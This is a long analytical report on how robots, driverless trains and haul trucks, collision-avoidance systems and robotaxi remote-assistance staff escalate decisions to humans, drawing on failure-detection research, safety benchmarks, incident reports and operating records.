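In the sorting test, help nearly doubled the success rate. But the robot needed help at least once in 92 percent of trials, and a fleet that asked this often would need almost as many supervisors as robots. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary jobs should prompt fewer questions. The test had only 50 trials per method, so the measured success rate of 74 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 62 to 86 percent.

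In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87 percent of trials but completed only 76 percent of the tasks. The gap comes from trials in which the robot failed to carry out a correct plan, and asking a person about the plan cannot prevent those failures.

### Detecting failure during a task

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so there may be no list of options to score. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most such robots carry out the instruction without asking anything, and proposes a dialogue to settle ambiguous instructions first. Other researchers look for signs that a task under way is failing.

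A robot may be in trouble if its plan changes sharply. The VLA model π0, as *FailureSpot* (2026) describes, predicts 50 movements, carries out the first five and then predicts again, so a detector can compare the new prediction with the 45 movements left over from the last one. Other detectors measure how widely the possible next movements are spread, or how unfamiliar the camera image is. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the VLA model's internal activity, using only the final outcome of each run as the label.

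*FailureSpot* follows *SAFE* in setting the alarm threshold by conformal prediction. The threshold changes over the course of a run because a robot's failure score rises and falls even when everything is going well. The calibration examples are successful runs, so a 5 percent setting limits false alarms to about 5 in 100 successful runs. It does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures. Even an alarm that went off at random in 5 percent of runs would meet the limit. A buyer told that a detector has a "95 percent guarantee" needs to ask which error the figure limits.

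*VLA-FAIL* (2026) tests a method that raises an alarm if either of two signals crosses its threshold, using six real tasks and a simulation benchmark. Using both signals catches more failures, but if each gives false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, the pair can give them in up to 10 percent. The alarm also has to come early enough to prevent harm, because one that sounds after a load has slipped can help an investigator but can't protect a person underneath.

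An alarm is more useful if it also indicates what has gone wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector on a real robot could identify the type of failure at the moment of its first alarm. In familiar cases, the detector was right 54 to 57 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers labelled the training data, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In unfamiliar cases it was right 13 to 22 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A supervisor who gets such an alarm still has to work out the problem. Under the theory section's model of a failing robot, a robot should ask for help if its diagnosis is less than 59 percent likely to be right, so this one should ask even in familiar cases.

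### Longer tasks

Longer tasks create more chances for error and generate more questions. KnowNo's sorting robot asked for help in 58 percent of steps. If the three steps in each trial were independent, it would ask at least once in 93 percent of trials, close to the observed 92 percent. A robot that has to finish a 20-step task 90 percent of the time needs a success rate of about 99.5 percent at each step.

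For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues give each calibration sequence the lowest score that the right action received at any step, which makes the guarantee apply to the whole task. However, a longer sequence is more likely to contain a low score, so the cut-off tends to fall and the robot asks for help more often.

A robot also has to track its progress through a task. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's work and passes the movements to a VLA model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model placed video frames in the right one of five bands of task progress 57.4 percent of the time. It was much better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. These are the company's own figures. That error is harmless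 for many tasks, but a warehouse robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 1.4 m in 0.96 seconds.

A robot that has wrongly recorded a valve as closed will not ask for help with it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore say that verification should compare the goal with the observed state of the world, not just ask the same model whether it succeeded. A pressure sensor downstream of the valve would be enough for this check.

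### Changed lighting, objects and wording

A conformal guarantee no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the calibration examples. In the warehouse example, the right action scored below 0.20 in about 10 percent of scenes. If dim lighting raises that share to 30 percent, the robot will discard the right action three times as often as the operator intended. The basic method does not detect this, and the robot may not ask more questions.

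Newer work tries to prepare for such changes. *FailureSpot* sets its threshold on tasks the robot has seen and tests that threshold on tasks the robot has not seen. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses the first camera image and the instruction to estimate what kind of change the robot faces, then uses that estimate to help predict failure. It also describes a version of *SAFE* that adds contrasting images and instructions to the detector's training and calibration. These methods help most with changes that someone thought to include. An unexpected change, such as a new supplier's reflective packaging, can still distort the scores.

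Engineers can find out which changes matter by varying one thing at a time. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) does this with 66 basic scenarios, separately changing the arrangement of the scene, the wording of the command and the visual input. If a robot copes with a rearranged shelf but not with a rephrased command, its operator could restrict it to a fixed set of commands.

Recalculating a threshold is quick. The calibration methods in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* take between 0.1 and 1.3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Collecting the examples is harder, and a quarry that has three dust storms a year may need several years to collect enough varied scenes in thick dust. Until then, it is sensible to treat thick dust as outside the operating envelope.

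### Benchmarks of physical safety judgment

A robot can also fail to ask because it does not recognise a danger. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models can judge physical risk. The original version appeared in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), its score was the share of a model's safe-or-unsafe judgments that matched those of human raters.

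Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, replaced an earlier test with ASIMOV-2.0. They used AI models to turn injury reports from US hospitals into written scenes and short videos, which five people then rated. In one scene, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model being tested must name the most likely injury, rate its severity, and judge what would happen if a robot immediately told the grandmother.

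Another part of the benchmark gives the model a robot's physical limits. For example, each arm can carry 10 kg, objects between 10 and 20 kg need both arms, and anything heavier is forbidden. The model must then look at a picture and point to the objects the robot may lift. It fails if any point lands on a forbidden object.

| Task | Items | Results of leading models, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
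| Name the likeliest injury from text | 319 | 92.3% correct on average |
| Judge the effect of a proposed action | Same 319 | 74% correct at best |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury on video | 287 | Gemini 2.5 Pro within half a second in 56% of videos |
| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | 164 | Violations in 38.6% of cases at best, 75% at worst |

The models did worse as the task moved from describing a danger to acting on it. GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text. The smaller, faster models that a robot could run on board generally scored lower still. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.75 seconds from the raters' last moment to intervene. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 1.1 m in that time, nearly all of the 1.2 m stopping distance calculated earlier.

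These models are now more than a year old. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test more relevant to escalation. It measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human intervention when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores. Hansen and Xu say that Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperformed other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby, and that it halted a humanoid robot when someone was close. Yet Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, which would rule out driving the quarry's trucks. Such work includes transportation and any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

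ASIMOV-2.0 cannot show whether a model asks for help when it should. Jindal and colleagues removed scenes on which the raters disagreed too much. That is reasonable in a test that needs right answers, but scenes that divide five people are among those a robot should most often refer to a person. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that even ASIMOV-Agentic does not address what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A model could assess every physical risk correctly and still have no information about the quarry's ban on trucks in the crusher area during maintenance.

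### Whether good answers predict safe movement

A model that can describe a hazard may not avoid it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test with 450 hazardous tasks in simulated homes, in which models rejected only 5 to 10 percent of the hazardous instructions. In another benchmark, AGENTSAFE, even models that were good at perceiving hazards rejected almost no hazardous instructions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) concludes that many of these systems perceive hazards but do not consider them when they plan and act.

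Newer models refuse more often, at least in blatant cases. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six models control of a pair of robot arms and four unsafe instructions. In most trials, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll. Such instructions are rarely a concern in a mine or warehouse, where a robot needs to notice when a legitimate instruction, such as "clear the aisle", has become dangerous because someone has walked in.

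*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores a robot's movements. It checks each recorded run against up to eight kinds of physical constraint and counts the run as safe only if it satisfies every constraint that applies. It scores the task separately, so a robot that delivers a cup but breaks a constraint on the way gets credit only for the delivery. The benchmark does not score how close the robot comes to people, because that would need additional signals.

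To find out whether a model's answers predict how it moves a robot, researchers would have to test the same model on both. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) evaluates eight VLA models on physical safety and two embodied foundation models on safety reasoning, so it offers little basis for linking the two. Comparing benchmarks is also difficult because, as *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) observes, many do not state whether they test the model alone or the whole system. A robot with a laser scanner, for example, can be much safer than its model's score suggests.

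### Three triggers for escalation

An institution can have a machine escalate when its confidence is low, when an independent monitor raises an alarm, or when it meets a situation on a fixed list.

| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | Ambiguous instructions and close calls | Errors the model makes with high confidence |
| An independent monitor | Odd movements, unexpected objects, results that don't match the goal | Failures that look normal, and those that affect the monitor too |
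| A fixed list | Listed situations, however confident the model is | Anything nobody listed, or a listed situation the machine fails to recognise |

A robot that relies on its confidence score won't ask for help when the same mistake produces both the wrong answer and the high score. Suppose a quarry truck's software takes a person kneeling in a dusty jacket for a shadow and puts the chance of harm at 1 in 10,000. That is below the threshold of 25 in 10,000, so the truck drives on. Halving the threshold would send the controllers more questions, but the truck would still not ask about this case. KnowNo has the same weakness. If a wrong action scores 0.97, it is the only one above the cut-off, and the robot carries it out. The guarantee allows for such cases within its 10 percent, and they can include the most dangerous ones. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that even a well-calibrated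 warning is useful only if another part of the system acts on it.

An independent monitor, such as the laser scanner described earlier, can catch the truck's error because it does not use the truck's classification. Detectors like *SAFE* are less independent because they read the internal activity of the model they check. If the model has represented the person as a shadow, the detector may find nothing unusual. Suppose a low-confidence trigger misses 20 of 100 errors and a monitor misses 30. Together they would miss 6 if their misses were unrelated, but 20 if the monitor missed every error the trigger missed.

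An institution can extend the checkpoint from the theory section to a fixed list of all the situations it wants a person to decide. The machine should be able to recognise each situation on the list without judgment. "Entering the crusher area" depends only on the truck's position, whereas "a person on the road" depends on the same perception that failed in the example. If each moving truck in the quarry needed one such approval an hour in addition to asking its questions, the average wait for a free controller would rise from about 20 seconds to about a minute.

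Confident errors do not appear in the record of questions, because the trucks did not ask for help when they made them. To find these errors, the quarry has to check a random sample of the decisions the trucks made alone. If staff check 100 a week, they need 12 weeks without finding an error to reach the 1,200 decisions the quarry's threshold requires. The count starts again after a software update that changes the trucks' perception.

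## Operating records from rail, mining, aviation and manufacturing

The robots in those tests had to interpret vague instructions in cluttered rooms. Machines that have worked alone for many years mostly have an easier job, because their operators removed much of the need for judgment beforehand. Their records show how a division of authority holds up over millions of hours with ordinary staff and worn equipment. But the records come from systems that lasted, so their incident counts leave out failed attempts at automation. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a US government-funded study that included visits to ten mines, describes an underground mine that gave up on self-driving loaders because they could not make the tight turns off its spiral ramp. Another mine, Northparkes in Australia, succeeded only on its third attempt.

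### Driverless metros

The international standard IEC 62290 grades train automation by who handles driving, doors and emergencies. Railway News' *The Ghost in the Machine* describes four grades above fully manual driving by sight.

| Grade | Driving and braking | Doors and departure | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 1 | Driver, with automatic braking if the train speeds or passes a red signal | Driver | Driver |
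| GoA 2 | Automatic | Driver | Driver |
| GoA 3 | Automatic | Attendant on board | Attendant on board |
| GoA 4 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic systems and the control room |

Even a GoA 4 train follows a limit sent to it by radio instead of observing the line and judging whether it is clear. RATP (2016), the Paris metro operator, describes a system in which each train radios its position to a computer responsible for one zone of the line. That computer sends back the limit the train may not pass, and a computer on board calculates a safe speed. If the limit is 100 m ahead and the train brakes at 1 m/s², it may travel at no more than about 50 km/h, or slightly less to allow for reaction time. If the messages stop, the train still may not pass the last limit it received.

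The remaining question is whether a person has got onto the track. Tunnels and fences keep most people out, and platform doors that open only when a train is in place block the largest remaining way in. Vancouver's SkyTrain has run without platform doors since the 1980s, relying on sensors that stop trains when something enters the track at a station. Sensors are cheaper to build than doors, but they reintroduce the problem of false alarms.

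Trains depart without individual approval from the control room. Its staff step in when a train reports a fault, a passenger uses the intercom or an alarm goes off. They can hold trains at stations, cut the traction power or send someone to drive a failed train by hand.

UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018, with a total length of 1,026 km. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* gives 1,686 km for 2023, 56 percent of it in heavy metros. UITP had expected the length to triple by 2023 if confirmed projects kept to plan. The two counts evidently define a metro differently, but the length did not triple on either definition. Driverless lines still make up only 9 percent of the world's metro length.

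These figures measure adoption, which is indirect evidence of safety because cities would probably not keep extending systems that often hurt people. A proper comparison would compare injuries per passenger on driverless and staffed lines of similar age. New driverless lines often have platform doors and new signalling, which might explain most of any safety advantage over old lines.

Automated rail lines have had serious accidents. In 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, but the control system operated as if they had received it. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an employee manually driving an empty train went the wrong way and hit an automatic train carrying 213 passengers. Switching between automatic and manual control also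 causes problems in mines.

### Driverless haul trucks in Western Australia

Mining companies first put driverless haul trucks into commercial service in 2008, in Chile and Australia. By 2022 there were 1,070 worldwide, 706 of them in Australia. *WA leads way on autonomous vehicles*, from the Australian vehicle industry body HVIA, cites a count of 3,832 in July 2025, by which time China had more than Australia.

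The trucks drive themselves only inside a designated area called an *autonomous operating zone*. NSW Resources' *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant Guideline* takes its definition of the zone from the standard ISO 17757. Staff called builders draw the roads and loading points in a virtual model of the pit, and a controller directs the traffic. Each truck follows its assigned path and brakes for any object it detects there. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023), which draws on interviews with 25 employees of one mine, reports that a truck cannot tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle, so a person has to clear the object before the truck continues.

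Manned vehicles in the zone carry a position transmitter and a screen that shows each truck's upcoming path. A vehicle without this equipment may enter only with an escort that has it. Caterpillar's *Cat Command for Hauling* adds a stop device that each person entering the zone carries and can use to immediately halt every autonomous machine in the area. Everyone in the zone therefore has the authority to stop the trucks, though only a few people can direct them.

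*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, advises operators to separate the trucks from people where possible, control entry to the zone, log every change to the control system and design equipment to fail to a safe state. Under the code, the mine should be at least as safe as a manned one, even when communications fail. Operators may use other methods that protect workers equally well, but a court may treat the code as evidence of what was reasonably practicable. Operators have to report a truck that fails to stop on command but not one that fails to start.

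The code does not cover remote operations centres, which is now a large gap because controllers in Perth direct some of the trucks. The regulator told the trucking publication Fully Loaded about this arrangement after two collisions in 2019.

#### Reported collisions and their causes

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents involving driverless trucks in the regulator's public database for January 2010 to May 2021. In 18 of them, a manned vehicle got in the way of a truck, and seven of these ended in a collision. Ten incidents involved trucks sliding on wet roads, and another ten began when a mechanical or electrical part failed.

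WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a 2014 collision between an autonomous truck and a water cart at BHP's Jimblebar mine. A controller had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection that existed in the control system but was not marked on the ground. The water cart's driver, who was coming the other way, did not realise that the truck would turn. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time, and the driver suffered minor injuries. The truck had followed its instructions correctly, and the error was in the mine's procedure for adding roads to the virtual model.

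The screens in manned vehicles, which are meant to prevent such surprises, can also cause them. One driver came within about 4 m of a truck while looking at a screen mounted between the front seats. Another drove through an intersection less than 10 m from a truck that had braked for their vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that this driver relied on the truck to stop, which could be fatal on a wet road.

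People also ignore the rules of controlled areas in operations where haul trucks have human drivers. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes supervisors at one such operation who drove into a controlled area without following the entry process and collided with a haul truck.

Drivers handled rain better, however, because they saw the road getting wet, slowed down and warned each other by radio. A driverless truck's operating envelope depends on how wet the road is, but the truck cannot detect this itself, so it relies on a person to set a lower speed for that stretch. At Jimblebar, loss of traction accounted for 27 percent of the incidents with driverless trucks. In March 2019 two of them, travelling at 14 and 27 km/h, collided there after heavy rain. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* notes that the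 code contains no guidance on heavy rain beyond a general remark about suspending work in bad weather.

#### Restarting after a lost signal

Some of the most worrying incidents occurred when trucks that had stopped correctly started again. DMIRS, then the regulator, describes one in *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021). In December 2019 a communications trailer failed and two trucks stopped. They still had a signal, but other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the system was keeping a safety bubble around those vehicles. Staff assumed the trucks themselves had lost their signal and sent two operators to drive them away by hand. As the operators were about to board, someone deactivated the last of those vehicles. The bubble disappeared and both trucks resumed their last command, with two blasts of the horn. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of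 the way.

Whoever deactivated that vehicle unknowingly set two trucks moving. The trucks were in "exception" mode, in which they stand still but may resume by themselves, rather than "suspended" mode, in which people may approach them. Indicator lights showed which mode the trucks were in, but the operators did not look at them. DMIRS also lists staff's ability to override functions designed as critical safety controls as a cause.

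Ten months earlier, a truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine had stopped when the Wi-Fi failed. When the signal returned, its laser sensor detected a parked truck behind it, but it still reversed into that truck. At Goonyella in Queensland, a driverless truck hit an excavator. *Implications autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports that the chief inspector found no defect in the equipment and that his inspectorate told mines to review how they start up after communications outages. The rules on who may restart a machine therefore also have to cover indirect triggers, such as a returning signal or the deactivation of a nearby vehicle.

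#### Whether the trucks are safer

The published comparisons all favour driverless trucks, but by very different margins. The largest study of individual incidents, *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), analysed 998 incidents at one mine in Western Australia.

| Comparison | Manned, or before | Driverless, or after |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Tinto: near-collisions per million truck hours | 2.76 | 0.27 |
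| Jimblebar: all truck incidents per million hours, as given by Haight and Burgess-Limerick | 590 (financial year 2014) | 51 (financial year 2018) |
| One mine, financial years 2014 to 2018: average incidents per million hours, from Pascoe and colleagues | 968 | 866 |

The second and third rows seem to come from the same research at the same mine, yet one shows a fall of more than 90 percent and the other a difference of about 10 percent. Averaging the yearly rates without weighting them by hours may explain the gap. Suppose driverless trucks had 10 incidents in 5,000 hours in their first year and 50 in a million hours in their last. The yearly rates would be 2,000 and 50 per million hours, which average 1,025, but the rate over all the hours would be about 60. Without the hours and incidents for each year, outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

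The Rio Tinto figures come from the company. Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that most of its driverless sites are in Australia, so those sites may differ from the others in ways besides automation. Near-collisions are a narrower category than incidents. Driverless trucks might be far better at avoiding other vehicles and still slide out of their lanes often, which would fit Pascoe and colleagues' conclusion that automation changed the mine's risks without eliminating them.

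A single mine could hardly settle the matter from its own records. If the quarry's 40 trucks each ran 6,000 hours a year, they would have a near-collision about every 18 months at Rio Tinto's manned rate and about every 15 years at its driverless rate. Three years without a near-collision would give the quarry's managers only weak evidence that they had reached the driverless rate. To learn much sooner, mines would have to use common definitions and pool their records.

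The figures also reflect little of the strain on the people who remain. One controller told researchers that each controller looked after about 25 trucks, with one builder to help, and called the work relentless. At Northparkes one person could control four loaders, but the crews found that too tiring and settled on three. Three machines can also be too many for one person to supervise. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in 2019, a trainee supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers was trying to find a fault in one when another reversed into an excavator and kept pushing for about 14 seconds. No collision-avoidance system was in operation.

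The driverless trucks are workable mostly because the mining company controls its own land. It owns the roads, can put a transmitter in every vehicle and can send everyone home when it rains. A driverless taxi operator also has remote staff who help stopped vehicles, but it does not own the roads and cannot put transmitters in other people's vehicles or clear the streets in bad weather.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

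The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a form of runtime assurance, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. The pilot still judges whether flying low is wise. Defence Blog notes that the system takes over only at the last moment and then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it.

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command gives the design rule that the system should activate only when required to prevent a collision with the ground. In practice, the limit for avoiding nuisance activations is the 1.5 seconds from the pilot tests. An aircraft diving at 250 m/s covers 375 m in that time, so the system has little room for errors in its map or position estimate.

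Jackman's 2016 account, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, counts the student pilot's rescue as the fourth confirmed save. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The newest count, from Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page as it appeared in November 2024, is 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. These counts amount to four saves in the first two years and eight in the next eight.

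These numbers come from the system's developers, but they are unusually good evidence that it prevented crashes, because the recorded flight path shows where the aircraft was heading and how little time was left. With most safety measures, nobody knows which accidents would have happened without them. However, a count of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent, unneeded pull-ups and flights on which the pilot had switched it off. The laboratory also says that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths, but twelve saves cannot confirm that without a matching count of failures.

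This division of authority works because the ground doesn't move and the system doesn't have to recognise anything. The system needs only one manoeuvre, and waiting any longer would almost certainly be fatal. Avoiding another aircraft is harder because the other pilot may turn as well. Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners generally indicates which way to fly, and the pilots carry out the manoeuvre.

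Garmin's Autoland, a civil system, takes over for much longer. It can fly a small aircraft to an airport and land it if the pilot becomes incapacitated. AIN's *Emergency autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026) reports its first use in a real emergency, when the cabin of a twin turboprop lost pressure and the system engaged by itself. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. They were in cloud and icing over mountains, and they chose to let the system finish the flight. It landed near Denver. This is only one flight, but it is a counterexample to the idea that people defer to automation only through inattention, because the pilots knew what the system was doing and had reasons to think it would do better than they would.

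### Workers' authority to stop a job or production line

In the other three cases, a machine often stops itself. Many factories, oil platforms and building sites instead depend on a worker who is willing to stop the machine.

Toyota gives every assembly worker a cord to pull when something looks wrong. The first pull lights a signboard and calls a team leader, who has until the car reaches the end of the workstation to deal with the problem. If the leader cannot, the line stops there, at a point where the other workers have finished their tasks. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case on Toyota's plant in Kentucky reports that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift on average, or about every 40 minutes, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. The figures describe one plant, and a teaching case is weaker evidence than a controlled study, but they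 show that workers there used this right daily.

Pulling the cord first escalates a problem to a team leader, and a stop can follow. The initial pull takes about a minute of the leader's time, so the cord is worth pulling on a slight suspicion.

Stop-work policies in oil, gas and construction usually lack this intermediate step. Since 2013, US rules for offshore oil and gas have required operators to give everyone on a platform the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. A separate person, who holds "ultimate work authority", decides when work may resume. A worker who raises a concern therefore halts the job and then has to wait for a superior to decide whether the concern was justified.

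Weber and colleagues named the main deterrent to stopping work in the title of their 2018 *Safety Science* paper, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done." Others notice the delay at once and can trace it to the person who stopped work, but nobody sees the accident that a good decision prevented. A subcontractor's employee who hopes to be hired again has even more reason to keep quiet. A written policy granting the right to stop work doesn't remove these pressures. Responding quickly and courteously whenever a worker calls out a problem probably does more, especially when the call turns out to be unnecessary. Toyota's team leaders do this many times a shift.

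Such a policy is hard to judge by counting stops. A site with none in a year may be safe, or its workers may be afraid to stop work. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that the better-led units recorded more drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. For the same reason, a rise in stops after a new policy may be a good sign. To tell whether workers are holding back, a manager can look at how many stops turned out to be unnecessary. If none did, workers are probably waiting until they are certain there is a problem.

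The number of trucks that a stop device halts also matters. Suppose a worker on foot in the quarry presses a device that halts all 40 trucks for ten minutes. At $300 a minute for each truck, this costs $120,000. If the harm would cost $1,000,000, pressing the device is worth the money only when the chance of harm is above 12 percent. Halting just the nearest truck would cost $3,000 and be worth it above 0.3 percent. Workers in front of a truck should not have to make this calculation, but they quickly learn which button annoys the controllers. An operator that wants early warnings could keep the general stop for emergencies and add a second button that halts one truck and calls a controller.

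## Operating records of robotaxi fleets and their remote staff

Robotaxis on public streets repeatedly encounter situations their software cannot handle. Staff in distant offices help through *remote assistance*, giving a driverless vehicle information or advice without driving it. Most of the public evidence about this work dates from 2026. That February, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven companies, and in March federal investigators described a case in which a remote worker gave a car the wrong answer.

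### From question to answer

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate one of its trucks from a distance. The replies from robotaxi companies describe much the same sequence:

1. The car meets a doubtful case, such as a pickup area that other vehicles have blocked. It slows or stops if it has to.
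2. It sends a question to the remote centre with views from its sensors and, in some systems, a plan of its own.
3. Software assigns the question to a free agent, who at Waymo must hold a certificate for that type of request.
4. The agent answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors now detect, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.

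Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its remote agents answer a car's request for help in "a matter of seconds" on average. A car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and in most cases it resolves the matter before an agent replies. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how often cars are stuck. Waymo also describes a car that waited to take an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

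If nobody answers its request for help, an Aurora truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. When staff at Motional, a robotaxi developer, cannot fix a problem remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone out.

### Advice, remote driving and moving a stopped car

When remote staff advise a car, its software still controls the steering and speed. When they drive it remotely, they control both through a radio link, so a delayed picture or a lost signal can directly cause a crash. Staff can use either method to move a stopped car a few metres, and companies differ in what they allow.

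Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays an analysis by the news site Electrek, reports that in August 2026 one remote operator hit a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph and another hit a dumpster at about 1 mph. In two earlier crashes, remote operators hit a metal fence at 8 mph and a construction barrier at 9 mph. A car has about 20 times as much kinetic energy at 9 mph as at 2 mph, so Tesla's higher speed limit matters even though both speeds sound slow. Staff take over where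 the car has already failed to get through, so some scrapes are to be expected. But Tesla does not disclose how often they take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate.

Markey asked each company to list crashes in which remote staff played a part. Tesla did not answer that question in its March 2026 reply, although two of the five crashes had already happened.

Moving a car after a crash can be a serious decision, even when software does the driving. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked from 17 mph but still hit a child near a school, then stopped in the traffic lane. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had already walked to the side of the road and reported minor injuries. When a Cruise robotaxi pulled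 over after a different crash, a pedestrian was underneath it.

### Staffing and delay

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. Only US staff handle collisions and talk to the police.

The ratio cannot be compared directly with the fan-out limits in the supervision experiments, because these agents take the next question from a shared queue instead of watching particular cars. This uses their time efficiently, but each question may come from an unfamiliar street.

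*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compiles data on the delays between cars and remote staff. The figures below come from the companies and cover one-way transmission.

| Company | One-way delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from overseas (medians) | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms as a rule, 500 ms at worst | No |
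| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
| Aurora | Not given | No |

Markey's office infers that Waymo's overseas centres add risk, partly because of the longer delay. Waymo replied that the route through the network matters far more than physical distance. Yet distance accounts for over half of the additional 100 milliseconds, since light in an optical fibre takes roughly 55 milliseconds to cover the 11,000 km from San Francisco to Manila. It is more important, though, whether the extra delay changes an agent's answer. A car at 25 mph moves 2.8 m in 250 milliseconds, which would be dangerous if the agent were steering. The delay matters much less if the agent takes several seconds to say whether a lane is closed and the car checks the path again before it moves. Markey's office acknowledges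 that no research or federal standard has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

The office also objects that Waymo's overseas staff hold Philippine driving licences instead of American ones. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules. An error rate for each centre would show whether the training is good enough, but neither side has published one.

Working conditions vary too. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, so an agent under pressure to clear a queue may have to sacrifice one for the other.

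### The undisclosed rate of intervention

None of the seven companies told Markey how often staff intervene. Aurora replied that the frequency varies, and May Mobility said that such numbers are confidential and not comparable between companies. Motional said only that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent in 2026. This change could mean that total interactions fell sharply or that other kinds of request increased. Waymo called its figures trade secrets but said that requests per mile had fallen over time.

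The senator's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy and that the refusals cast doubt on their openness. The second point is stronger. A company might have commercial reasons to hide a low rate of help as well as a high one, so the refusals don't show that the cars rely heavily on people. In a letter asking the federal vehicle safety regulator to investigate, Markey (2026) grants that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

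Waymo maintains that the total number of requests its cars send to remote staff is not material, because the cars resolve most of them on their own. That would be a reason to publish separate counts of the requests sent, the answers used and the plans changed by an answer, rather than to withhold all of them.

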